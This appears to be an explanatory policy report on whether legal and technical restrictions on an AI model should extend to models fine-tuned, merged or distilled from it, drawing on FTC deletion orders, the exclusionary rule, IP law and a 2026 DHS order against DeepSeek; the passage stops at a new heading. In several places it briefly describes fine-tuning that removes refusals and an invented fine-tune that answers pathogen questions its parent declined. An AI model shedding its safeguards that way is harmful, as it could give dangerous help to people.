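# Should safety restrictions on a model carry over to models distilled or fine-tuned from it?

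## How one model is made from another, and what restrictions attach to models

A restriction on an AI model is a limit that a government, court, developer or buyer sets on who may use, sell, modify or keep the model. They may set it because the model behaves dangerously or because its developer trained it unlawfully. Restrictions usually name a single model, but developers routinely build new models from existing ones by training an old model a little further, averaging it with another, or training another model on its answers. Whoever restricts a model (the parent) therefore also has to decide whether the restriction covers its descendants, meaning every model made with the parent's weights or outputs, directly or through intermediate models.

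Such families can be large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and found lineages almost 40 generations deep. One of IBM's Granite language models had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. The map includes only links that developers chose to record.

### Weights, training and outputs

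A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly each unit in a neural network acts on the units in the next layer. A large model has billions of them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, building up the model's output. Someone who holds the weights can also read the probabilities and the intermediate values inside the network (the activations). A customer who uses the model through a company's website or programming interface usually gets only the text.

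Training sets a model's weights. The network predicts the next token of existing text, and a training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training refines the base model for use, with less computation and more human labour. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests during this second stage. They reuse existing models largely because pre-training is expensive.

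### Routes that copy weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights on a smaller dataset. The descendant starts as an exact copy of its parent. A developer can then update all the weights, or freeze them and train a small add-on called an adapter. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), works on the large tables of weights inside the network. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps that table fixed and adds to it the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and one 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or less than 1% as many. A developer can share those numbers as a separate file. The file contains none of the parent's weights but is useful only when loaded with the parent, so a rule that defines descent by copying fits it poorly.

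*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that most generative models there use adapters. About half of the derivatives of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 use them, compared with the overwhelming majority of derivatives of the newer Flux and Llama 3. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts downloads instead of models, and attributes 21% of them to fine-tunes, 16% to models with continued pre-training, and 4% to quantized copies, which store the same weights at lower numerical precision. About 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of derivation away from the original, which a rule covering only the first generation would miss.

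Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, review methods that run from plain averaging to more selective schemes, and none of them needs additional training. Plain averaging requires models with the same internal layout, and in practice developers mostly merge fine-tunes of one base model. That has a consequence which a little algebra brings out. If a merge takes 40% of model A and 60% of model B, and both began as the same base model, then

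merge = 0.4 × A + 0.6 × B = base + 0.4 × (A − base) + 0.6 × (B − base).

The merge keeps all of the shared base and 40% of the changes from A's training. How much of A's behaviour survives has to be tested by experiment, because it cannot be worked out from the percentage alone.

### Routes that pass on only outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the method's principles, traces it to work in 2006 that trained small classifiers on data from larger ones, and to a 2015 reformulation in which the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each possible next token, take the teacher's probability, multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, and add up the results. Suppose that the teacher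 gives three candidate tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085,

and it reaches zero only when the student matches all three. Training lowers the average of this quantity over every position in the text. As *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) points out, the full distribution is a richer signal than text. Text would show one chosen token, probably the first, with no trace of how close the others came.

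This form of distillation needs access that outsiders to a closed model seldom have. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some versions also align the student's activations with the teacher's, which requires the teacher's weights. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), the standard probability-based methods also need both models to share a vocabulary, so a student from another model family often has to be trained on text alone. In the text-only case, as *SODA* (2026) describes it, the developer has a list of prompts, each paired with the teacher's response, and trains the student to give those responses a high probability. If the teacher writes out its intermediate steps before answering, the developer can also train on these reasoning traces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable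 models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models.

The term "distillation" has also broadened. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) applies it to training in which a strong model grades the student's attempts. In that case, the student may receive only scores from the teacher. Sokhansanj stresses that distillation from a closed model never involves copying the teacher's weights or source code.

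Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, whether or not anyone wants the new model to imitate the writer. Developers use it to save on human labelling, and they sometimes collect it unintentionally from web pages that contain a model's text. Text-only distillation differs in purpose, since it aims at imitation, but *KDFP* does not make this distinction and counts synthetic data among the distillation methods. In both cases, the new model receives text from the earlier model, and training on that text adjusts the new model's weights.

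Distillation is in itself an ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, also calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" and notes that laboratories distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Companies also distil rivals' models. Sokhansanj recounts that Elon Musk testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. A rule that treated every distilled model as suspect would therefore cover many of the industry's ordinary products.

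### Two meanings of "carry over"

A restriction can carry over legally, because a statute, an order or a contract extends it from parent to descendant. Such a limit can bind the holder of a descendant that behaves nothing like its parent. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative to pass on the agreement too, including its list of forbidden uses. But across 320,065 parent–child links on Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found that the child had a different licence in about 15% of cases (roughly 48,000), usually one with freer terms. Gemma's licence was most often replaced by Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such use restrictions. Some of those changes may have been permissible, but Laufer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of enforcement.

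The other meaning is technical. A developer has trained the parent to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a pathogen, and the descendant may or may not refuse them too. Whether it does depends on the weights, the new training data and what the second developer wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users can undo the safety training of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by fine-tuning them. It is less clear whether distilled models keep their teacher's safeguards. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to, though its post offers no test of such a model. Sokhansanj treats it as an open question whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them, and wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study it.

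A model can have a legal restriction without a trained-in one, and vice versa. A fine-tuned model may have lost all its refusals but still be covered by a strict licence, and a student model may refuse everything its teacher refused although no rule covers it. For a regulator worried about danger, the case for a legal limit is strongest when the trained-in limit is gone.

### The kinds of restriction

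Existing restrictions on models take five main forms: deployment bans, procurement bans, licence terms, duties to test or safeguard, and deletion orders. They differ a good deal in how far they extend along the chain of models derived from the original.

A deployment ban forbids certain people from running or using a model. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices. Virginia's order forbids agency employees and contractors from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

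A procurement ban applies to buyers. Nagle (2026) reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* that the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in July 2026 to remove DeepSeek products and exclude them from purchasing, and published the order in October. The order already contains a carry-over rule of a sort, because it extends to third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek's implementations, according to EconoTimes in *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Agencies will have trouble tracking those products, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

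Licence terms and the terms of service of closed models are private law, and generally bind only those who accepted them. Sokhansanj writes that distilling another company's model often breaches its terms of service, but that an ordinary breach of this kind does not generally violate the US computer-fraud statute.

A safeguard or testing duty allows a model to stay in use but requires someone to document, evaluate or monitor it. The EU's AI Act places such duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute (the total computation used to train it).

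The harshest measure is a deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement. In its 2021 settlement with the photo-app company Everalbum, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to destroy, within ninety days, any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" unlawfully collected user data. The company later confirmed that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) counts three more such settlements, with WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, with Edmodo, and with Rite Aid. Earlier orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data, as the law firm Weil noted in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* separates data-based deletion orders from use-based ones, which suggests that the remedy can serve more than one purpose. A deletion order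 cannot fully remove a model once its developer has published the weights, because hosting sites can take down their copies but nobody can recall the copies on private machines.

### An invented family of models

The following six models are invented. They share one parent, P, and between them they cover all four routes of descent.

| Model | How its developer made it | What it received from P |
| --- | --- | --- |
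| P | Post-training of a base model; an authority has now restricted it | – |
| F | Fine-tuning of P, with 1% of P's training compute | All of P's weights, as a starting point |
| M | Merging of 40% P with 60% of an unrelated fine-tune of the same base | 40% of P's changes to the base |
| S | Distillation into a student with the same base as P, on 200,000 filtered outputs | Text |
| T | Distillation into a student from another model family, on a million of P's reasoning traces | Text |
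| C | Training from scratch on a corpus in which 2% of the tokens came from P | Text |

S and T differ in their starting weights as well as in the amount of text. S started from the same weights as P (shared initialization), but T did not. If C's corpus held ten trillion tokens, the 2% that came from P would be 200 billion, probably far more of P's text than S or T saw, even though C seems the least closely related to P.

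Existing rules differ widely in which of these models they would cover. F starts from all of P's weights, but its maker would take on none of a provider's duties under the European rules, because making F took only 1% of P's compute, far below the threshold. The Everalbum wording would cover all five descendants, including C, if an authority applied it to P's weights and outputs.

An authority that has restricted P has to settle several questions in order before it can choose between results like these. It first has to identify the reason for the restriction, because a finding that P's developer used pirated books and a finding that P helps to build weapons call for different facts about F or T. The reason shapes the definition of the descendants that the restriction covers. The authority then has to prove that a particular model meets that definition, since its owner may deny any connection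 with P, and measure what the model inherited. Only then can it weigh the exceptions: that the model would have existed without P, that the link has grown weak, or that its maker acted in good faith. Finally, it chooses a measure and the date or condition on which the measure ends. The exceptions are already developed in the exclusionary rule, which keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of US criminal trials. Courts built them around the aim of deterring unlawful conduct, and at each step it is unclear whether they also help to contain a hazard.

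## Stating the reason for a restriction: unlawful training or unsafe behaviour

A finding of unlawful training concerns how the developer made the model, for example with personal data collected by deception. A hazard finding concerns what the model does or can do, however properly its developer behaved. The two often occur together. In its complaint about the three Chinese laboratories, Anthropic both accuses them of fraud and warns about missing safeguards. But they give an authority different reasons to restrict a model's descendants: unlawful training is a reason to restrict those that benefit from the violation, while a hazard is a reason to restrict those that inherit the danger.

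US criminal courts have spent more than a century deciding how far to trace what was gained from a wrongful act, and their rules are the obvious ones to borrow.

### From seized papers to derived evidence

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures but contains no rule about evidence that officers obtain by violating it. The Supreme Court created one, the exclusionary rule, in *Weeks v. United States* (1914). *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* recounts that police arrested a man and searched his house, both without a warrant, and took letters that prosecutors then used against him. The Court held that the letters should have been returned to him and kept out of the trial.

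Prosecutors soon tried to get round it. On 25 February 1919, officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at their homes. While the two men were in custody, Justice Department representatives and a US marshal went to the family's lumber company and took all the books and papers they found, "without a shadow of authority", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). A judge ordered them to return the originals, but the government had already photographed and copied the important ones. It used what it had learned to draw up a new indictment and issued subpoenas for the originals. When the company refused to produce them, the court fined it $250 for contempt and ordered Frederick Silverthorne imprisoned until he complied.

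The government argued that the Constitution protected the papers but not the knowledge it had gained from them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, replied that this argument reduced the Fourth Amendment to "a form of words". He wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all", but that if the government learned the same facts from an independent source, it could prove them like any others.

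The doctrine got its name from a wiretapping case, *Nardone v. United States* (1939). The U.S. Supreme Court had already overturned the defendants' first conviction, for frauds on the revenue, because the prosecution had relied on wiretaps that a federal statute prohibited. At the second trial, the judge refused to let the defendants question the prosecution about how else it had used the intercepted calls. Justice Felix Frankfurter held that they must have a chance to prove that a substantial part of the case was "a fruit of the poisonous tree", and that the government could then try to show an independent origin. He cautioned, however, that the causal link between the wiretaps and the evidence could become "so attenuated as to dissipate the taint", and that any request to exclude relevant evidence was "heavily handicapped" because it conflicted with enforcing the criminal law.

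A longer chain of events led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963). Early on 4 June 1959, federal narcotics agents in San Francisco, acting on a tip from a man they had just arrested, broke down the door of James Wah Toy's laundry and handcuffed him in his bedroom. Toy told them he knew of a man called Johnny who had heroin. The agents went to the house he described, where Johnny Yee handed over just under an ounce of heroin. Yee named Toy and a man known as "Sea Dog" as his suppliers. Toy identified Sea Dog as Wong Sun, and the agents arrested him. A few days later, after his release, Wong Sun returned voluntarily and made a statement, which he refused to sign but admitted was accurate.

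The U.S. Supreme Court excluded Toy's words in the bedroom and, as evidence against Toy, the heroin they led to. It held that Wong Sun's statement was admissible because his release and voluntary return had left only a thin connection with his unlawful arrest. The heroin was also admissible against Wong Sun, because taking it from Yee had not violated Wong Sun's rights. The Court's test, as quoted by the study site Casebriefs, is whether the police obtained the evidence through "exploitation of that illegality" or by "means sufficiently distinguishable to be purged of the primary taint".

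The purpose of exclusion is deterrence. An officer who knows that neither the evidence nor anything it leads to will count in court has less reason to search illegally. *Herring v. United States*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, says that courts developed the rule to deter federal and state governments from violating the Fourth Amendment. The Service's *Davis v. United States* says that courts apply the rule only where exclusion will achieve "appreciable deterrence" and its benefits outweigh its burdens on the justice system, and that since 2009 the Supreme Court has looked mainly at how culpable the police were. Some scholars reject this account and regard exclusion as a remedy owed to the person searched.

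The rule has four exceptions. The independent-source exception admits evidence the police also obtained separately and lawfully. Inevitable discovery admits evidence they would have found lawfully anyway. Attenuation admits evidence whose link to the unlawful conduct has become weak enough to disregard, as with Wong Sun's statement. Good faith admits evidence from officers who reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, for example because they relied on a warrant.

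### How well the analogy fits AI models

The exclusionary rule binds the state. Holmes pointed out in *Silverthorne* that the government had planned the raid, or at least approved it afterwards, so the case did not involve "the wrongful act of a stranger" and the government could not benefit from it. With AI models, the wrongdoer is usually a company, and the state imposes the restriction.

The more general idea that wrongdoers should not keep what they gained from the wrong still applies. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* calls this the disgorgement principle. In its example, an embezzler puts $100,000 of an employer's money into a property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, although it lost only $100,000. An unlawfully trained model is a gain of this kind, and so is a smaller model that the same developer distils from it. However, the embezzler's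 employer receives the property, while nobody receives anything when a model is deleted under an order or when a court excludes evidence.

Courts also exclude reliable evidence. The Silverthornes' books were genuine, and Yee did take heroin from his drawer, however the agents had learned of it. The courts accept a less complete trial in order to improve police conduct. An authority that acts on an unlawful-training finding may be making a similar trade. A model trained on pirated books can be safe, accurate and useful, and deleting it gives up those benefits to deter other developers. Acting on a hazard finding doesn't sacrifice a sound model, because the finding is that the model itself is unsafe.

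*Wong Sun* shows a less obvious mismatch. At a single trial, the same heroin was inadmissible against one defendant and admissible against the other. Taint in this sense depends on who committed the wrong, who suffered it and who now wants to use the result, rather than on the thing itself. By contrast, a model that gives working instructions for making a pathogen gives them to anyone who asks, whoever owns it.

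Causation matters for both kinds of finding, but in different ways. The exclusionary rule keeps evidence out because it derives from a wrong. With a hazard, a model's descent from a dangerous parent is only evidence that it may be dangerous too. A fine-tune of that parent should be tested early because it started from the parent's weights, but if it passes reliable tests, its ancestry does not make it dangerous. A dangerous model unrelated to the parent needs just as much attention as one descended from it.

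### Two cases in which the reasons diverge

Suppose that P, in the invented family, was trained on pirated books but is otherwise harmless. T's maker is a separate company that knew nothing about the books. It paid for access to P, collected a million of P's reasoning traces on mathematics and used them to train T as a tutor for schoolchildren. T cannot recite any of the books, and tests find nothing dangerous in it.

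A regulator concerned with hazards has no reason to restrict T. A regulator who wants to deter piracy has some reason, but less than T's descent from P suggests, because deleting T would punish T's maker and leave P's developer with the fees it had already collected. The case for restriction is stronger if P's developer made the descendant itself. A company that could distil P into S, delete P and go on selling S would lose very little, much like the officials who gave back the Silverthornes' papers but kept the photographs. Deterrence therefore depends much more on who made the descendant and who profits from it than on what the descendant does.

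Suppose instead that P's developer licensed every book and broke no law. P knows enough virology to help someone make a pathogen, but it refuses to. F's maker lawfully fine-tunes P for customer service, and F turns out to answer the questions that P refused. Nobody has done anything wrong, so a rule modelled on exclusion gives the regulator no ground for restricting F. Yet this case is clearly the more urgent of the two. The regulator needs to know whether F's help is good enough to matter and whether other fine-tunes of P behave the same way. Neither question depends on whether the makers were honest or their data was legal.

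An authority with both complaints against a parent model should therefore record them as separate findings, because each applies to its own set of descendants and needs its own evidence. To show unlawful training, the authority needs training records and evidence of commercial relationships. To show a hazard, it needs tests of the individual models. If it merely declares the parent "tainted", the owner of a dangerous descendant may reply that it acted honestly, which may be true but is irrelevant to whether the model is dangerous.

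### Deletion orders that already reach derived models

The Everalbum settlement was one of a series of orders to delete derived models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, issued the first in 2019. The table sets out four of these orders, with their operative words as quoted in Hutson and Winters's *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2022) and in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*.

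| Order | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete besides the original data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Its Facebook app collected identifying details after promising not to | "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" the data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about whether they could choose face recognition | Models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" users' biometric information |
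| Kurbo and WW (2022) | Their weight-management service collected children's data without proper notice to parents or verified consent | Models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the children's information |
| Rite Aid (2024) | The pharmacy chain used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable precautions | "any data, models, or algorithms derived" wholly or partly from the shoppers' photos and videos |

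The first three follow the logic of the exclusionary rule closely. Everalbum switched on face recognition by default. Its website implied from July 2018 that users had a choice, but those outside three US states and the European Union could not turn it off until April 2019. The company then allegedly used their photos to develop its own face-recognition technology, which Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called "the fruits of its deception". Another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, argued similarly, in a passage that Mintz quotes, that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it. She traced the FTC's authority to its power to order relief reasonably tailored to the violation. She also appealed to deterrence, with the message "Not worth it" for other companies tempted to do the same. Neither commissioner's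 argument depended on the models being dangerous.

Cambridge Analytica had collected information on more than 50 million Facebook users, but it shut down before the FTC filed its complaint in 2019, so the first order could only deter others.

Small differences in wording could matter for later generations of models. Suppose WW had trained a model on the children's data and then distilled it into a second model using only the first model's outputs. The second model would have "originated", at least in part, from the children's data, so the Cambridge Analytica formula would probably cover it. It is less clear that WW would have developed it "using" the children's information, since its training set would have contained none. The orders offer little help with such questions because Cambridge Analytica did not oppose its order and the other companies in the table agreed to theirs in settlements.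 The orders are therefore better evidence of what companies will accept than of what a court would impose on a company that contested the case.

The Rite Aid order differs from the other three and is the closest of the four to a hazard finding, because the FTC's complaint was about how the company had used face recognition. The FTC did not directly allege that Rite Aid had collected the images illegally. From 2018 the chain installed systems from outside vendors to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, it did not test their accuracy before using them and did not keep track of false alarms. In one incident, staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her with an entry described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

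Yet the deletion clause still defined the models by their data, covering those derived from images that Rite Aid had collected while running the system. These may not have included the vendors' model that produced the false matches. The clause barring Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years was more useful for preventing further misidentification of shoppers. An authority that responds to unsafe behaviour with a remedy designed for unlawful training can therefore delete models other than the one that caused the harm.

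Rite Aid also had to tell third parties that had received its images to delete them, along with any models derived from them. This was the first FTC order of this kind to include such an instruction. The third parties had not signed the settlement, so it is unclear what would have happened if they had refused. In 2024, the FTC obtained deletion orders against Avast, Cerebral and X-Mode. Two of the orders required the company to tell third parties to delete data, and one of those instructions also covered models and algorithms.

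Other authorities have sought or ordered the same remedy. Texas sued Meta in 2022 and asked for the destruction of any neural network "trained or improved using" biometric identifiers unlawfully captured in the state, but the settlement did not require this. In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model that estimated how likely users were to have insufficient funds. Alipay had built the model with data from about 40 million KakaoPay users, obtained without their proper consent.

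Margot Kaminski, reviewing the scholarship for the online journal Jotwell in 2025, pointed out that the FTC's use of deletion accelerated after the Supreme Court curtailed its power to recover money in 2021. She suggests that commissioners may have been trying to replace the tools they had lost. If so, deletion spread partly because it was available, and its popularity is weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

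### Data-based and use-based deletion

Christina Lee, a law scholar at George Washington University, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the term "algorithmic disgorgement" now covers two remedies that work the same way but have different justifications. Data-based orders target a model because something was wrong with how the developer obtained its training data, regardless of what the model does. Use-based orders target a model because its use causes harm, so a discriminatory hiring model would be a candidate even if every record in its training set were lawful. Lee places Rite Aid between the two.

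Litigants sometimes give both reasons in the same case. A mother who blamed the chatbot company Character.AI for her son's suicide sought deletion, arguing that the company had taken the boy's personal data to train its models and, separately, that the chatbot was dangerous in foreseeable use. If the company had never trained on his conversations, the first claim would fail but the second would be unaffected.

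Lee traces data-based deletion to disgorgement and the fruit of the poisonous tree, and use-based deletion to product recalls, where regulators do not need to show that the manufacturer broke any rule. The recall of Takata airbags, which eventually covered more than 42 million vehicles in the United States, began because the airbags were rupturing and injuring people, before regulators had found the root cause of the defect. Recalls also range from a warning label to a repair to removal from the market, whereas a deletion order has no such range.

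The Takata case also shows how a restriction based on danger can carry over from one product to another. The recall reached General Motors and many other carmakers because their cars contained the same kind of airbag, whether or not the carmakers had done anything wrong. A regulator that has found P hazardous has a similar reason to examine F and M, which contain some or all of P's weights. The comparison is limited because further training can strengthen, weaken or remove a model's dangerous behaviour, whereas an airbag is the same component in every car and a mechanic can check whether a car has one. The presence of P's weights in F therefore does not settle whether F has P's defect.

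Recall law also fits AI hazards badly in the evidence it requires. Lee explains that a recall generally requires a pattern of failures in ordinary use, because isolated accidents happen with every product. Regulators treated the first reported Takata rupture as an anomaly and acted only after more ruptures. That threshold is sensible for a model that gives bad medical advice to one user in a thousand. For a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, the authority would have to act before anyone was harmed, relying on tests of the model's capabilities. A hazard finding is in this sense broader than Lee's use-based category, since it can rest on what a model can do as well as on harm it has already caused.

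Lee is sceptical of deletion in both forms. Several companies usually contribute to an AI product, so an order may barely affect the one at fault while doing serious harm to others that built on the same model. According to Jotwell, she allows that an order may still be justified where the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great. The first condition corresponds to a finding of unlawful training and the second to a finding of unsafe behaviour, and either could be met without the other.

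### Lemley's case for limits in intellectual property

Intellectual property law is a closer parallel to unlawful training than police searches are, because companies commit most of the wrongs. *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (Lemley, 2017) examines what should happen when someone infringes a right while making a product that does not itself infringe. For example, a researcher who discovers a new drug using a patented microscope without permission may have infringed the microscope patent, but the drug does not infringe it.

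Lemley's first objection to following every fruit is that causal chains have no natural end. Suppose a driver hits your car, and you are so distracted at work that you submit a poor bid. Your employer loses the contract, its share price falls, and a retired shareholder has a heart attack from the stress. Each event may have caused the next, but no court would make the driver pay for the heart attack. Civil law normally limits liability to consequences that are sufficiently direct and foreseeable. The same difficulty arises with model C, and would arise with nearly any new model if stray P text on the web were enough to carry the restriction over.

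Intellectual-property law has no consistent answer. Copyright courts refuse to block a finished work that contains none of the copied material, even if its maker copied along the way. On that approach, a finding that P's developer had pirated books would not by itself justify restricting a student that could reproduce none of them. Patent law takes a middle position. Courts will not ban a non-infringing product, but a jury once awarded Monsanto $1 billion because DuPont had used Monsanto's patented soybeans in research, even though DuPont had not yet brought a product to market.

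Trade-secret law goes furthest. It can make a company liable for using stolen knowledge of which approaches fail, even though nothing in the final product contains the secret. Courts can also cancel the time gained by stealing a secret, using a head-start injunction. In Lemley's example, Anne needs two years to bring her secret invention to market, at which point the secret will be public. Benjamin steals it after one year and could launch a year sooner than he could have honestly, so the court bars him from selling for one year.

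Lemley would replace these inconsistent rules with three factors. The first is how different and valuable the defendant's own contribution is, because the more the defendant added, the more the public loses from a ban. The second is whether the infringement was wilful. Penalties can deter deliberate infringement, but people who infringe by accident can avoid them only by also holding back from legitimate business. The third, about which Lemley is more hesitant, is whether the rights owner can get an adequate remedy against the infringement itself. He thinks owners could easily abuse this factor to claim more money, and would mostly confine it to infringements that are hard to detect.

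Lemley would limit the doctrine rather than abandon it. He thinks trade-secret law is right to cover products derived from misappropriated secrets by default, since misappropriation is usually deliberate and hidden. In other areas of intellectual property law, he would generally let owners recover the value they contributed to a substantially new product but not stop its sale.

The factors give plausible results when applied to unlawful training. A laboratory that distils a rival's model through thousands of fake accounts acts deliberately, and outsiders have trouble seeing what went into the training set, so two factors favour extending the restriction to the student. The extent of the laboratory's own contribution would still count. The honest maker of the mathematics tutor T has a much stronger case, at least on wilfulness and probably on contribution. A head-start ban would also suit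 some of these cases. If illicit distillation saved a laboratory nine months, a nine-month ban on releasing the student would remove roughly what it gained.

A ban of that length would be arbitrary for a hazard, because help with a pathogen is no safer in the tenth month than in the first. Lemley designed his factors to allocate profits and incentives, and none of them measures danger. The contribution factor could even favour leniency for a more dangerous model. Suppose a developer adds new virology data and the ability to operate laboratory equipment to a dangerous parent model. That large contribution gives the developer a strong claim to leniency under a test meant for inventors, but the result may also be the most dangerous model in the family.

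## Defining which descendants a restriction covers

Once an authority has stated why it is restricting a parent model, it must define which other models the restriction covers. Lawmakers and companies have variously based their definitions on who developed a model, whether it contains the parent's weights or learned from its outputs, how much computation went into changing it, or how it behaves. These definitions can give very different results when applied to the invented family. F is a fine-tune of P, and M is a merge. S and T are students trained on P's text. S starts from the same base as P, while T starts from another model family. C is a new model with 2% of P's text in its training corpus.

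### The DeepSeek order

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dated its order against DeepSeek 24 July 2026 and published it in the Federal Register on 20 October. The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the notice at length. The purchasing ban covers DeepSeek and its affiliates. Civilian agencies must also remove these companies' products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems or systems for compartmented intelligence. American businesses and individuals may also keep using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

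An agency that wants to keep a product can request an exception in writing within 60 days of the order. The request must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on mission-critical work, and describe any other safeguards the agency could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice leaves unclear how the 60 days relate to the July date. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

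The phrase about third-party products determines how many descendants the order covers, and Bot Mutiny's account doesn't define "DeepSeek implementations". Suppose P is a DeepSeek model. If an implementation is a running copy of the model, and a product counts only when it contains or calls one, the order covers software built on F and probably software built on M, but not T, which has none of P's weights and never calls P once it is finished. But "developed using" can also refer to how a product was made. On that reading, the order covers T, because its maker ran P to produce a million reasoning traces. It would also cover C if C's maker generated the text itself, though perhaps not if the maker collected the text from web pages. Taken literally, the phrase even covers an accounting program with no AI in it, if the programmers had DeepSeek write some of the code.

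DHS's stated reasons support the narrower interpretation. Most concern where data goes. DeepSeek's servers are in China, its accounts collect personal information, and the Chinese government could end up with whatever federal staff type into its applications. None of this applies to a copy of F on an agency's own servers, which need not send anything to DeepSeek. DHS also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a reason to worry about F and M, but a weaker reason to worry about T unless a vulnerability can pass through text. DHS did not give unlawful training as a reason. Six weeks after the date of the order, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, but Bot Mutiny reports that the order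 does not cite their advisory.

The politicians who welcomed the order mixed the two kinds of reason. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model" in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), and in the next sentence called it a tool to "spy, steal, and subvert export controls". If the order were based on theft, there would be a case for covering every product DeepSeek profits from. If it is based on the flow of data to China, the natural class to cover is every product that sends data there, whichever model it runs.

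The phrase is hardest for contractors to apply. In 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order under the same act, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), it covered all products and services of Acronis and its affiliates, so a contractor could comply by checking suppliers' names. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a contractor may neither supply a covered article nor use one in performing the contract, and Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) adds that the Acronis prohibition took effect with new contracts and modifications of old ones. Under the DeepSeek wording, a contractor would have to know how each supplier made its software, and often how that supplier's own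 suppliers made theirs.

Cautious companies may avoid anything connected with DeepSeek. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the order to influence software firms and cloud providers that it does not bind. Vague wording can have this effect even without enforcement. Companies also cannot count on a court to interpret the act narrowly. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington read the act broadly when it upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, although that dispute was not about derived models.

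China objected to the ban as a whole. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the US of overstretching national security and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

### Definitions by name, owner or country

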